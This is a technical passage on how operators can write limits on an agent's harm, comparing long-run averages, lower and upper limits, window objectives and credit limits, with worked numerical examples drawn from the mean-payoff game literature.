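Even useful early harm can be unfair to the people who suffer it. Chichilnisky and colleagues discuss Kenneth Arrow's argument about a first generation that can invest its income to benefit all later ones. Each unit it gives up yields a fixed return in every later period, forever. If all generations count equally, the total return outweighs any sacrifice short of the generation's entire income. Arrow thought it morally unacceptable to demand so much of anyone, and saw this as a reason to discount the future.

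Another response is to ask who ends up better off. Lauwers describes an axiom called Hammond equity for the future, which justifies a sacrifice by the first generation if it permanently benefits all later generations and still leaves the first better off than the later ones. For example, the axiom justifies lowering the first generation's welfare from 10 to 8 to raise that of every later generation from 4 to 5, but it does not justify lowering the first generation's welfare to 3.

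This problem largely disappears when the same people bear the early harm and enjoy the later benefits. A firm that loses money while it tunes its own trading system, for example, is making an investment. The problem remains when a hospital's dosing system makes mistakes on its first patients, because they are harmed for the sake of others.

### A rule for the specifier

An operator may ignore early harm only if a separate guarantee keeps it small, it is reversible, and it falls on people who later benefit. This rule is a synthesis of the arguments above, not a result from the literature.

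The guarantee has to hold from the first step, so a limit on the average isn't enough. For a memoryless policy that surely meets its limit in a model with five states, the bound of 36 units on excess harm might qualify, but the corresponding bound for a million states, almost nine million units, would not. Reversibility is a separate condition because a small total can still include a permanent injury, especially if the operator counts only the accident. The harm must be reversible for the people affected as well as for the equipment. The last condition rules out cases where one group is harmed for another group's gain.

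Each of the last three cases below fails exactly one condition:

| Early harm | Small by a separate guarantee | Reversible | Falls on later beneficiaries | May be ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trading system loses part of a small, fixed stake of its owner's money | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A heating system wastes its owner's electricity, with no cap on the amount | no | yes | yes | no |
| A medical device may permanently injure one of its future users, and at most one | yes | no | yes | no |
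| A delivery system causes a capped number of short delays in one town, to improve service in another | yes | yes | no | no |

If a condition fails, or the operator can't establish that it holds, the limit has to count harm from the first step.

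## Choosing between the lower and the upper limit of the average

An operator may still want to bound the long-run average, either because the early harm meets these three conditions or to supplement a rule that covers the start. If the average never settles, the operator has to decide whether the bound applies to the lower or the upper limit of the averages. The same conduct can satisfy the bound under one choice and badly violate it under the other.

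### Blocks that keep doubling

Suppose the agent does 3 units of harm on the first day, none on the next two days, 3 units a day on the next four, none on the next eight, and so on. Harmful and harmless blocks alternate, and each is twice as long as the one before. With c = 1, the history develops like this:

| Last day of the block | Daily harm in the block | Total harm so far | Average harm per day | Excess harm |
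|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 15 | 2.14 | 8 |
| 15 | 0 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 31 | 3 | 63 | 2.03 | 32 |
| 63 | 0 | 63 | 1 | 0 |
| 127 | 3 | 255 | 2.01 | 128 |
| 255 | 0 | 255 | 1 | 0 |

The average is exactly 1 at the end of every harmless block. At the end of every harmful block it is slightly above 2, and it gets closer to 2 each time. To find the lower limit, take the lowest average from day m onwards and let m grow. To find the upper limit, do the same with the highest average. In symbols,

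lower limit = lim inf H(n)/n = lim (m → ∞) of inf {H(n)/n : n ≥ m},

upper limit = lim sup H(n)/n = lim (m → ∞) of sup {H(n)/n : n ≥ m},

where inf and sup are the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound. Here the lower limit is 1 and the upper limit is 2.

This agent complies if the operator requires the lower limit of average harm to be at most 1. That requirement means only that the average must keep returning to 1, or arbitrarily close to it. In the first 1,048,575 days, the average equals 1 on ten days and exceeds 1 on all the others. The agent fails if the operator instead requires the upper limit to be at most 1, because for every level above 1, such as 1.01, the average would have to stay below that level from some day on.

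The excess harm also differs from the excesses in the earlier histories because its peaks grow in proportion to time. When a harmful block ends on day n, the excess is n + 1. The rule that an average limit permits only excesses negligible compared with n therefore holds for the upper limit of harm, but not for the lower one.

### Faster and slower growth

Now let each block be b times as long as the one before, for any b above 1. Late in the run, if the latest block has length L, the earlier ones have lengths of about L/b, L/b², L/b³ and so on, so all the blocks together last about L × b/(b − 1) days. The blocks of the same type as the latest have lengths of about L, L/b², L/b⁴ and so on, which add up to about L × b²/(b² − 1) days. Dividing the second total by the first shows that this type makes up about b/(b + 1) of all days. The share of harmful days therefore moves between about 1/(b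 + 1), at the end of a harmless block, and b/(b + 1), at the end of a harmful one.

If the harmful days are all worst days, with 10 units of harm each, the swings are as follows:

| Growth factor b | Share of harmful days | Average harm per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 48% to 52% | 4.8 to 5.2 |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | 3.3 to 6.7 |
| 9 | 10% to 90% | 1 to 9 |
| 99 | 1% to 99% | 0.1 to 9.9 |

With b = 9, the agent complies with c = 1 under the lower limit of harm, although each time a harmful block ends, nine tenths of all its days so far have been worst days. If b itself keeps growing, the lower limit falls to 0 and the upper limit rises to 10, so the agent complies even with c = 0.

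The swings fade if the blocks grow too slowly. After day n, one more day changes the average by at most about 10/n, so moving the average by 1 unit takes at least n/10 days. If each block is only one day longer than the last, the blocks soon become too short to move the average that far, and it settles at 5.

### Reversing the sign

It's easy to confuse the two limits when translating between harm and payoff. Since w = c − h, the average payoff is c minus the average harm, and it is lowest when the average harm is highest. So

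lower limit of payoff = c − upper limit of harm.

Velner (2012), in *Finite-Memory Strategy Synthesis for Robust Multidimensional Mean-Payoff Objectives*, uses the same identity to turn lower limits into upper ones by multiplying every number by −1. An operator thus has two readings to choose from:

| Reading | Condition on harm | Same condition on payoff | Doubling blocks with c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
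| Strict | upper limit at most c | lower limit at least 0 | fail (harm 2, payoff −1) |
| Lenient | lower limit at most c | upper limit at least 0 | pass (harm 1, payoff 0) |

The literature has no common convention. Of the two versions mentioned earlier, Brice's is strict and Gaba's is lenient. Brice uses the lower limit ("lim inf"), but in Velner's main example the lower limit is lenient because the player tries to keep costs down. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) uses the lower limit for a game between a player who wants a high payoff and one who wants a low payoff, so it is strict for the first player and lenient for the second.

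An operator who copies "mean payoff at least 0" from a paper may get either the lower-limit or the upper-limit reading. Writing out the stricter lower-limit reading in terms of harm is safer: for every ε > 0, there is a day after which the average harm since the start never exceeds c + ε.

### When the choice makes no difference

If an agent with finite memory acts in a finite environment without chance or an opponent, its run eventually repeats a cycle, and the average converges. With chance, a finite-memory policy turns a finite MDP into a finite Markov chain, which moves between states with fixed probabilities and no further choices. Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) note in *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* that the two limits then agree on almost all runs. They could still differ if, for example, the results of a daily coin toss followed the doubling blocks forever,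 but the probability of this is 0.

Even when the limits agree, the average may take a very long time to settle. Suppose the agent uses a counter to repeat the first 20 doubling blocks forever. One cycle lasts 1,048,575 days and has an average harm of exactly 1, so both limits are 1 and the agent passes under the strict reading. The average since the start peaks at about 2 in the first cycle, 1.33 in the second and 1.05 in the tenth. But every cycle contains a harmful block of 262,144 days, or more than 700 years.

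The choice also doesn't affect whether an agent can guarantee the limit against an opponent in a game with finitely many states and a single kind of harm. Chatterjee and colleagues show that the agent can guarantee the strict limit exactly when it can guarantee the lenient one. If it can guarantee the lenient limit, it can do so with a memoryless policy, and the earlier bound of (|S| − 1)W on excess harm then applies. That bound divided by n tends to 0, so the same policy guarantees the strict limit.

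This result concerns whether a suitable policy exists and does not show that every policy meeting the lenient limit also meets the strict one. An agent that can choose each day between 3 units of harm and none could meet both limits by never doing harm, but if it follows the doubling blocks, it meets only the lenient one. An operator judging a particular agent still needs to choose between the two limits, unless the agent's policy is known to have finite memory.

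### Several kinds of harm

When there is more than one kind of harm, the choice can determine whether any suitable policy exists. Chatterjee and colleagues show this with a game that has one state and two loops. Suppose an agent has two working methods. One causes 3 units of injury a day and no pollution, and the other causes 3 units of pollution a day and no injury. The operator caps the average of each harm at 1 unit a day.

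If the agent switches between the methods in doubling blocks, its average injury harm follows the table above. The two averages add up to 3, so the average pollution also swings between about 1 and 2. Each average keeps returning to its limit, though never at the same time as the other, so the agent complies under the lenient reading. But it does 3 units of harm every day, even though the two limits together allow only 2.

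No policy can meet the strict limits. On any day, at least one of the two averages is 1.5 or more. So one of them is at least 1.5 on infinitely many days, which makes its upper limit at least 1.5.

Velner gives a similar example in which one action costs 9 on one scale and 1 on another, and the other action does the reverse. With finite memory, the larger of the two average costs is at least 5, and the agent achieves 5 by dividing its time equally between the actions. With unlimited memory, the agent can use one action until the average cost on one scale falls to 2, then use the other until the average on the other scale falls to 2, and keep alternating. Both lower limits are then at most 2, although whenever one average is 2, the other is 8. By the formula for growing blocks, each stretch has to be about seven times as long as the last, because the average on a scale is 2 only if the agent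 has used the action that costs 9 on that scale on one day in eight.

Unlimited memory can also help under the strict reading, but perhaps only slightly. *The Complexity of Multi-Mean-Payoff and Multi-Energy Games* (Velner, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2012) describes an agent with two states. Staying in one state earns 2 on one score and nothing on the other, staying in the other state does the reverse, and moving between them earns less. With finite memory, the two averages add up to less than 2. Under the strict reading, an agent with unlimited memory can reach 1 on both scores by making its stays longer and longer, and a finite-memory agent can get arbitrarily close to this. Under the lenient reading, unlimited memory achieves 2 on both scores, far more than any finite memory can.

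### How hard it is to check several limits

Velner and colleagues also determined how hard it is to decide whether an agent can guarantee several limits against an opponent. Under the lenient reading, the problem is in NP ∩ coNP, so both a "yes" and a "no" have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Under the strict reading, it is coNP-complete. A "no" still has a short proof, but a fast algorithm for every case would resolve a major open question by showing that P = NP. The problem is also coNP-complete if some limits are strict and others lenient, or if the agent may use only finite memory.

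The lenient problem is easier because the agent can attend to one harm at a time. Suppose that from every state it could guarantee each limit if that limit were the only one. After L steps, it picks one harm and follows the policy for that harm for at least LW/α more steps, stopping once the average payoff over this stretch is at least −α. The first L steps contributed at worst −LW to the total, so the overall average for this harm is at least −2α. The agent then turns to the next harm, and after each full round it halves α. With W = 9, L = 100 and α = 0.1, a stretch lasts at least 9,000 steps. The method relies on the same arithmetic as prefix independence, since each stretch reduces the effect of earlier payoffs on the average.

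An analyst can therefore check the limits separately, remove the states from which the agent can't guarantee one of them, and repeat. This requires solving about k × |S| single-limit problems for k kinds of harm. In March, Ohlmann (2026) wrote in *A symmetric recursive algorithm for mean-payoff games* that nobody knew a deterministic subexponential algorithm for even one limit. In November, Lu and colleagues gave a polynomial algorithm for games with any fixed number of chance states, including none. Combined with the reduction by Velner and colleagues, this algorithm solves the lenient problem in polynomial time.

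Checking harms separately doesn't work under the strict reading, because the agent must keep all the averages within their limits at the same time. Velner and colleagues prove that the problem is hard by turning a logical formula into a game. The formula is a list of clauses, each with three literals (variables or their negations). On each turn the agent names a clause and the opponent answers with one of its literals, which adds 1 to that literal's score and subtracts 1 from the score of its negation. If some assignment of truth values satisfies every clause, the opponent can always answer with a true literal. Then, at any late enough time, at least one score has an average below a fixed negative number, although which score it is may change. If no assignment satisfies every clause, any fixed set of answers includes both a variable and its negation, and the agent can alternate between the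 two clauses that receive those answers so that gains and losses cancel.

Without an opponent, the strict problem is easy again, since Velner and colleagues reduce it to a set of linear inequalities. Suppose the agent with two working methods spends shares x and y of its time on them. The limits require 3x ≤ 1 and 3y ≤ 1, but x + y = 1, so there is no solution.

The lenient problem is still useful as a quick first test, because an agent that can't guarantee the lenient limits can't guarantee the strict ones either. Passing is weak evidence that an agent can guarantee the strict limits, because the agent with two methods passes too.

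### Expected averages and averages along a run

If chance is involved, the operator also has to decide whether to average over the possible runs before or after taking the limit. Wang and Si take the limits of the expected averages. Lu and colleagues take the lower limit along each run and then its expected value.

*Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2022) uses two equally likely runs of daily payoffs, 0, 1, 0, 1, … and 1, 0, 1, 0, …, to show that the upper limit of the expected payoff can differ from the upper limit along each run. The expected payoff is 1/2 every day, so its upper limit is 1/2, but the upper limit along either run is 1.

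The doubling blocks give a similar example for averages. Suppose a coin toss at the start decides whether the agent follows the original history or its mirror image, with 0 in place of 3 and 3 in place of 0. The expected average harm is 1.5 on every day, so the agent meets a limit of 1.5 in expectation. But on both runs the average swings forever between 1 and 2. In general, when daily harm is bounded,

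expected lower limit ≤ lower limit of expected averages ≤ upper limit of expected averages ≤ expected upper limit.

For this agent the four numbers are 1, 1.5, 1.5 and 2.

The gap can be much wider. In an example adapted from *Pathwise uniform value in gambling houses and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2015), time is divided into blocks, each ending on roughly the square of the day on which it began. At the start of each block, the agent randomly chooses either to do 10 units of harm on every day of the block, with probability 1/20, or to do none. The expected harm is 0.5 a day, which is below c = 1, but almost surely infinitely many blocks are harmful. If the block from day 256 to day 65,535 is harmful, the average harm at its end is at least 9.96, and later harmful blocks bring the average even closer to 10. The upper limit of the average harm is therefore 10 on almost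 every run.

These differences can disappear when an agent acts optimally. *On Strategic Measures and Optimality Properties in Discrete-Time Stochastic Control* (2022) reports that, with finitely many states and costs that are bounded below, the best achievable average cost is the same for expected costs and for costs along a run. As with the games, this doesn't help an operator judge a policy that someone else has chosen.

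Whether to constrain the expected average or the probability of an acceptable run depends on whom the limit protects. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (2011) recommends expected values for the aggregate behaviour of many copies of a system, and the probability of acceptable runs for particular executions. If one copy in ten does 10 units of harm every day and the others do none, the expected average is 1 unit per day. That may satisfy someone responsible for the whole fleet, but not the people who live near the harmful copy. An operator can also impose both conditions. *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský, 2015) shows how to optimize expected averages while guaranteeing a minimum probability of acceptable runs, and gives algorithms that decide, in time polynomial in the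 size of the MDP, whether this is possible.

### Both limits ignore the start

The strict reading rules out swings that never fade, but it gives no more protection at the start than the lenient one. Both limits are prefix-independent. With c = 1, the readings compare as follows:

| History | Lower limit of harm | Upper limit of harm | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling blocks forever | 1 | 2 | pass | fail |
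| 1,000 harmless days, then doubling blocks forever | 1 | 2 | pass | fail |
| 1,000 worst days, then no harm | 0 | 0 | pass | pass |
| The first 19 doubling blocks, then no harm | 0 | 0 | pass | pass |

In the last history, the agent stops at the end of a harmful block, on day 524,287, after more than 1,400 years. Its average harm is then 2 and its excess harm is 524,288 units. It still passes under the strict reading, as does Wang and Si's agent, whose shortfall keeps growing. An operator who chooses the strict reading therefore needs a separate rule that applies from the first day.

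## Choosing a window objective that counts from the first step

A window objective is one candidate for such a rule. It requires the agent to make up for any harm above the limit within a bounded number of days.

However, the two standard window objectives apply the deadline only from some unspecified day onwards, so they are prefix-independent too. To protect the start, an operator needs a "direct" version, which applies the deadline from the first day, and also has to fix the window length in advance.

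### From "eventually" to "within a bound"

Window objectives grew out of research on specifications that combine a safety part (nothing bad ever happens) with a liveness part (something good eventually happens). Liveness sets no deadline. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn (2009), in *Finitary Winning in ω-Regular Games*, give the example of an elevator that must eventually answer every call. An elevator that takes one minute for the first call, two for the second and so on meets this requirement, but its growing delays would be unacceptable to users.

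A finitary requirement adds that a single bound must hold for all calls, but does not specify its size. Alur and Henzinger (1994), in *Finitary Fairness*, introduced the idea for schedulers, which decide which of several tasks runs next. Ordinary fairness requires only that the scheduler never postpones a task forever. Finitary fairness also requires that, for some number k, it never postpones a task more than k times in a row. With two tasks, l and r, the schedule l r l l r l l l r l l l l r … is fair but not finitarily fair, because the waits for r grow without bound.

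As Alur and Henzinger point out, a fair scheduler with finite memory and no randomness always has such a bound, so the stronger requirement excludes no scheduler of this kind. But no finite record can prove that a scheduler has violated the requirement, because after any finite sequence of decisions the scheduler can still continue in a way that respects some bound, though perhaps a very large one.

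Alternatively, the operator can specify the bound. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) distinguishes bounded liveness, where the bound d is given, from finitary liveness, where it is unknown. Both require the bound to hold only eventually. The elevator paper also limits delays only in the long run, so an unanswered request doesn't count if requests of that kind eventually stop. The work from which window objectives developed therefore already allowed a bad start.

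### Windows and when they close

Chatterjee and colleagues applied the idea to payoffs. A window opens on every day i of the run and closes on the first day when the payoffs from day i onwards add up to zero or more. If the agent stays within its limit on day i, the window closes the same day. If day i is a worst day, with a payoff of −9, the agent needs nine harmless days to make up for it, so the window closes on its tenth day at the earliest.

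A good window is one that closes within a given length ℓ. In symbols, the window from day i is good if

wᵢ + wᵢ₊₁ + … + wᵢ₊ₖ₋₁ ≥ 0 for some k between 1 and ℓ.

This is equivalent to an average harm of at most c over those k days.

The definition lets k be any number up to ℓ so that a longer deadline is never harder to meet. Suppose an agent alternates between 2 units of harm and none, with c = 1. Its payoffs are −1, +1, −1, +1 and so on. A window that opens on a harmful day totals 0 after two days and −1 after three. If the total had to be non-negative after exactly ℓ days, the agent would pass with ℓ = 2 and fail with ℓ = 3.

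Although a new window opens every day, it is enough to follow the oldest open one. Suppose the window from day 1 closes on day 20. The total since day 1 was negative on every day before day 20, so the payoffs from any later starting day up to day 20 add up to more than zero. Every window that opened in between has therefore also closed by day 20. Chatterjee and colleagues call this the inductive property of windows.

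They define four objectives, which differ in who chooses ℓ and in when the requirement begins:

| Objective | Condition on the run |
|---|---|
| Direct fixed, DirFix(ℓ) | for every i ≥ 1, the window from day i closes within the given ℓ days |
| Fixed, Fix(ℓ) | there is an m such that, for every i ≥ m, the window from day i closes within the given ℓ days |
| Direct bounded, DirBnd | there is an ℓ such that, for every i ≥ 1, the window from day i closes within ℓ days |
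| Bounded, Bnd | there are an ℓ and an m such that, for every i ≥ m, the window from day i closes within ℓ days |

A run that meets a direct objective also meets its counterpart without "direct", and a run that meets an objective with a given ℓ also meets the version where some ℓ must exist:

DirFix(ℓ) ⊆ Fix(ℓ) ⊆ Bnd and DirFix(ℓ) ⊆ DirBnd ⊆ Bnd.

Gaba adds that every run in Bnd has a mean payoff of at least 0, and that all these inclusions are strict in general.

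### The fixed and bounded versions ignore the start

The fixed and bounded window objectives are prefix-independent, so neither restricts harm in any finite opening stretch. Whether a window closes in time depends only on payoffs from the day it opens. If an agent meets Fix(30) and we put a century of worst days in front of its run, the windows that open after that century still close as before. The agent still meets Fix(30), but the day m from which the deadline applies comes a hundred years later. Nobody has to announce m in advance, so an agent that breaks the deadline today can still meet the objective by starting to comply later.

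With c = 1 and ℓ = 30, the average limit and the four objectives treat some earlier histories, and two new ones, as follows:

| History | Average | Bnd | Fix(30) | DirBnd | DirFix(30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 worst days, then no harm | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| 1,000 worst days, then 1 unit a day | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| 10 units on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, otherwise none | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
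| 10 units on square-numbered days, otherwise 1 | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| 4 worst days and 36 harmless ones, repeated | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| 3 worst days and 27 harmless ones, repeated | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The fixed and bounded objectives improve on the average. They reject the agent whose bad days fall on the square numbers, because it never makes up for any of them. But both objectives accept the two agents with 1,000 worst days at the start.

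The direct bounded objective also accepts one of those two agents, the one that does no harm after the bad start. That agent's window from day 1 closes on day 10,000, and the objective allows an ℓ of 10,000 because ℓ isn't set in advance. The other agent goes on to do 1 unit of harm a day, so it never makes up for the excess of 9,000 units and its window never closes. Only the direct fixed objective rejects both agents.

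### Two small examples

Chatterjee and colleagues illustrate the differences with two tiny games, whose payoffs Randour (2015), in *Games with Window Quantitative Objectives*, also shows. The agent has no choices in the first game. Its payoffs are +1 and −1, followed by −1 and +1 repeated forever. With c = 1, the first six days look like this:

| Day | Harm | Payoff | Total payoff since day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
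| 1 | 0 | +1 | |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 5 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| 6 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

Every window that starts on day 3 or later closes within two days, so the run meets the fixed objective with ℓ = 2. It doesn't meet that objective with ℓ = 1, which would require the agent to stop exceeding its limit from some day on. The window that starts on day 2 never closes, because the total since that day alternates between −1 and −2 forever. The run therefore fails both direct objectives, whatever the window length.

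The excess harm since any day never exceeds 2 units, but the agent fails because it never makes up for day 2. The agent with 1,000 worst days followed by none had an excess of 9,000 units and still met the direct bounded objective. Without a given ℓ, the direct version therefore tests whether the agent makes up for its excesses, regardless of their size.

The second game has an opponent. The agent begins each round with a day of 2 units of harm. The opponent then holds the agent for as long as it likes in a state where the agent does 1 unit a day, which is exactly the limit. When the opponent releases the agent, a harmless day ends the round. The payoffs in a round are −1, any number of zeros, and +1. The running total is always −1 or 0, so the mean payoff is 0 whatever the opponent does.

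If the opponent holds the agent for one day in the first round, two in the second and so on, the window that opens in round k takes k + 2 days to close. No ℓ is large enough for all later windows, so the run fails all four objectives. Holding the agent forever would defeat the direct objectives, because the window from the last day with 2 units of harm would stay open. It would not defeat the fixed objective, because every day from then on would have a payoff of 0 and its window would close at once.

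### How much excess harm the direct fixed version allows

Now suppose the agent meets the direct fixed objective with ℓ = 30, and take any day i. The window from day i closes within 30 days, at which time the excess harm since day i is at most 0. Another window opens the next day and also closes within 30 days, then another, and so on. The rest of the run is therefore a chain of closed windows. The excess since day i can be positive only while the current window in the chain is open. A window stays open for at most ℓ − 1 days before the day on which it closes, and each of these days adds at most W. So

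excess harm since any day ≤ (ℓ − 1)W = 29 × 9 = 261.

*Life is Random, Time is Not* (Brihaye, Delgrange and colleagues, 2019) uses similar bookkeeping. It extends an MDP so that each state also records how long the current window has been open and the window's total so far, which never falls below −ℓW.

The figure of 261 is far too pessimistic, because it assumes 29 worst days in a row and leaves the agent a single day to make up for them. Let H be the largest excess the agent can add in a day and R the most it can make up for in a day. If the excess in a window peaks at D after p days, then

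D ≤ pH, because each of those days adds at most H, and

D ≤ (ℓ − p)R, because the agent has at most ℓ − p days left to recover.

Multiply the first inequality by R and the second by H, and add them. The terms with p cancel, which leaves D(H + R) ≤ ℓHR, or

D ≤ ℓHR/(H + R).

With H = 9, R = 1 and ℓ = 30, this gives 27. The agent reaches 27 by doing as much harm as it can on each of the first three days, and it must then do no harm for the remaining 27 days. If it does any harm on the fourth day, it cannot close the window in time, so an auditor who knows R can raise the alarm that day instead of waiting for the thirtieth.

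| Window length ℓ | (ℓ − 1)W | ℓHR/(H + R) | Most worst days in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81 | 9 | 1 |
| 30 | 261 | 27 | 3 |
| 100 | 891 | 90 | 10 |
| 365 | 3,276 | 328.5 | 36 |

The second bound is also better when a single day can be catastrophic. Harm can't be negative, so a harmless day makes up for exactly c units and R = c. The bound is therefore less than ℓc, however large H is. With c = 1 and ℓ = 30, the excess stays below 30 units even if the agent could do 1,000 units of harm in a day. One such day would break the rule, since the agent would need 999 harmless days to make up for it. Unlike the bound of (|S| − 1)W for memoryless policies, the window bound doesn't grow with the worst possible day or the number of states, and it holds on every run that meets the objective, however much memory the agent uses.

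Because the bound applies from any day, the agent can do at most n + 27 units of harm over any n consecutive days. In 30 days, for example, it can do 57 units by doing 1 unit a day for 27 days and then the maximum of 10 units a day for three days.

A rule that checks each calendar month separately is weaker than the direct fixed objective with ℓ = 30. An agent could have three worst days at the end of one 30-day month and three more at the start of the next. Each month would average exactly 1, but the six worst days in a row would produce an excess of 54 units. The direct fixed objective rules this out, because the window starting on the first of those days would need 60 days to close.

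A window objective also prevents an agent from using past good conduct to offset later harm. Under a limit on the average since the start, 1,000 harmless days would allow 111 worst days afterward. Under a window objective, the surplus disappears as soon as the window closes, as Chatterjee and colleagues note in one of their proofs, so the agent can still have only three worst days in a row after 1,000 harmless ones.

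An auditor can also prove from a finite log that an agent has violated the direct fixed objective, which is impossible for a long-run average. In *Looking at Mean-Payoff through Foggy Windows*, Hunter, Pérez and Raskin (2018) remark that this objective "has the flavor of a safety objective", because the agent fails permanently as soon as one window stays open too long. A finite log can't prove a violation of the direct bounded objective if c is above 0, since enough harmless days could still close any open window.

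The operator can calculate a window length from an acceptable excess. The installation in the earlier example did 5 units of harm a day for ten days, an excess of 40 units. The agent needs 40 harmless days to make up for it, so ℓ has to be at least 50. But ℓ = 50 applies to the whole run, so the operator also has to accept excesses of up to 45 units at any later time.

If the operator limits several kinds of harm, Chatterjee and colleagues give each kind its own windows, which may close on different days, so the bound applies to each kind separately. They also mention a stricter version in which the totals for all kinds must recover at the same moment, but this version loses the inductive property. Suppose the payoffs for two kinds of harm are +1 and −1 on the first day, and −1 and +1 on the second. After two days both totals are 0, so the window that started on the first day closes. The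 window that started on the second day is still open, because its total for the first kind of harm is −1.

### How windows relate to averages and totals

The chain of windows also shows why a window objective is stricter than a limit on the average. The excess harm counted from some day m never exceeds (ℓ − 1)W. Divided by the number of days, this bound and the harm before day m both tend to 0. A run that meets the bounded objective therefore meets the average limit even on the strict reading.

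Lemma 2 of Chatterjee and colleagues describes the relation in both directions, for an agent that faces an opponent in a game with finitely many states and a single kind of harm:

| If the agent can guarantee | then it can also guarantee |
|---|---|
| the bounded window objective | a mean payoff of at least 0 |
| a mean payoff of at least ε, for some ε > 0 | the bounded window objective |
| the direct bounded window objective | a total payoff of at least 0 |
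| a total payoff above every threshold | the direct bounded window objective |

Total payoff is again the upper limit of the running totals. If windows chain together from day 1, the running total returns to 0 or more infinitely often, so its upper limit is at least 0. The converse fails in the game without choices, where the running totals are 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, 0 and so on. Their upper limit is 0, but the window from day 2 never closes.

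The agent needs a margin above 0 to turn a guarantee about the average into one about windows. Suppose all payoffs are whole numbers and a memoryless policy guarantees a mean payoff above 0. Every cycle that can occur then totals at least 1. As in the earlier argument about cycles, the days outside completed cycles lower the total by at most (|S| − 1)W. A stretch of (|S| − 1)(|S|W + 1) days contains at least (|S| − 1)W completed cycles, which is enough to offset that loss. Every window, including the one from day 1, therefore closes within that many days.

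In these games, the agent can push its total payoff above every threshold exactly when it can guarantee a mean payoff above 0, which is the margin in the last row of the table. So an agent that can keep its average harm strictly below the limit can meet a direct window objective of some length.

The game with the opponent who holds the agent shows why a mean payoff of exactly 0 isn't enough, and how small a margin above 0 may be enough. If the operator raises the limit from 1 to 1.1, the payoffs in a round become −0.9, any number of +0.1s, and +1.1. Whatever the opponent does, every window now closes by its tenth day, so the agent meets the direct fixed objective with ℓ = 10. Bordais, Guha and Raskin (2019) report in *Expected Window Mean-Payoff* that this trade-off is general. An agent that can force some mean payoff can also meet a window objective for any slightly lower threshold, if the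 window is long enough.

These results concern whether a suitable policy exists. Hunter and colleagues prove a version for a given policy. If the policy has finite memory and guarantees a mean payoff above 0, it also meets the direct fixed objective for some window length, which depends on the size of the model and of the memory. For example, the agent with 1,000 worst days followed by harmless ones needs about a thousand memory states to count its bad days, and its windows close within 10,000 days.

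A guarantee that some window length exists may therefore be of very little use. With W = 9, the formula gives 184 days for a model with five states and about 9 trillion days, or 25 billion years, for a model with a million states.

### What the direct versions still permit

The direct fixed objective limits how large each excess can get but not how often one occurs. An agent can have three worst days, do no harm for 27 days and repeat the cycle. Its excess harm never rises above 27 units and returns to 0 every 30 days. Over 30,000 days, or about 82 years, it has 3,000 worst days, three times as many as the agent with the long bad start.

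Harm within the limit can also go on forever. An agent that does 1 unit of harm every day closes each window on the day it opens, so it meets the objective for any window length. After 10,000 days it has done 10,000 units, as much as the agent with 1,000 worst days. A window objective spreads this harm more evenly, but an operator who wants to limit the total needs a separate cap.

The direct bounded objective doesn't limit the size of even a single excess, because any number of worst days can be followed by enough harmless ones to close the window. Each run has some finite bound, but nobody can state it in advance. Brihaye and colleagues give a small random system that meets the objective with probability 1, though no single window length works for all its runs.

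All four objectives also let later restraint offset earlier harm. This is reasonable for a queue that grows on busy days and shrinks on quiet ones, or for a battery that the agent can recharge, but much less so for injuries. If the agent injures people on its three worst days, the 27 harmless days that follow do nothing for them. A direct fixed window guarantees that the excess stays small, as the earlier rule for ignoring early harm requires. The operator still has to check that the harm is reversible and that the people harmed benefit later.

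### A limit of zero

When an operator can't assume that later restraint repairs harm, one option is to set c = 0. The payoff on each day is then −h, which is never positive. Payoffs of this kind add up to zero or more only if every one of them is 0, so a window closes only if the agent does no harm on the day it opens. The length of the window no longer matters:

| Requirement with c = 0 | What it amounts to |
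|---|---|
| Direct fixed or direct bounded window | no harm on any day |
| Fixed or bounded window | no harm from some day on |
| Long-run average | harm may continue forever if it becomes rare enough |

The direct versions become a complete ban on harm, so an agent's first harmful act violates them permanently. The fixed and bounded versions reject an agent that does harm on every square-numbered day, which a zero limit on the average accepts. But they still accept an agent that does the worst possible harm every day for a century, if the harm eventually stops.

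Here R = 0, so the bound ℓHR/(H + R) correctly gives a permitted excess of 0. For ℓ = 30, the cruder bound would still give 29 × 10 = 290 units.

A complete ban may be impossible to meet if the agent can't avoid small harms. The operator can instead combine a low limit with a short window. A window that closes after k days can contain at most kc units of harm, and k is at most ℓ, so no single day can have more than ℓc units. With c = 0.1 and ℓ = 30, the agent can never do more than 3 units of harm in a day. A worst day would break the rule because the agent would need 99 harmless days to make up for it. If the operator extends the window to 100 days, the rule allows a worst day again.

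## Choosing among credit limits, total caps and refinements of the average

A direct window objective limits the size of an excess by setting a deadline. An operator can also directly limit either the excess harm since the start or the total harm. Alternatively, the operator can keep the long-run average and use early payoffs to choose between policies with the same average, or record early harm in the state so that it affects an ordinary average.

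### A limit on the excess since the start

In a credit objective, the operator chooses an amount B, the credit, and requires that

B + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ ≥ 0 for every day n.

The sum of the payoffs is the negative of the excess harm E(n), so this condition is the same as E(n) ≤ B, or H(n) ≤ B + cn. With c = 1 and B = 27, the agent can start with three worst days, but a fourth would raise the excess to 36 and break the limit. An auditor can prove the violation from the log that same day.

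Every run that meets the direct fixed window objective with ℓ = 30 also meets a credit limit of 27, because its excess never rises above 27 counted from any day, including the first. The converse is false, because a credit limit doesn't require the agent to make up for earlier excess. An agent that has three worst days and then does 1 unit a day forever stays at an excess of 27, so it meets the credit limit, but its first window never closes.

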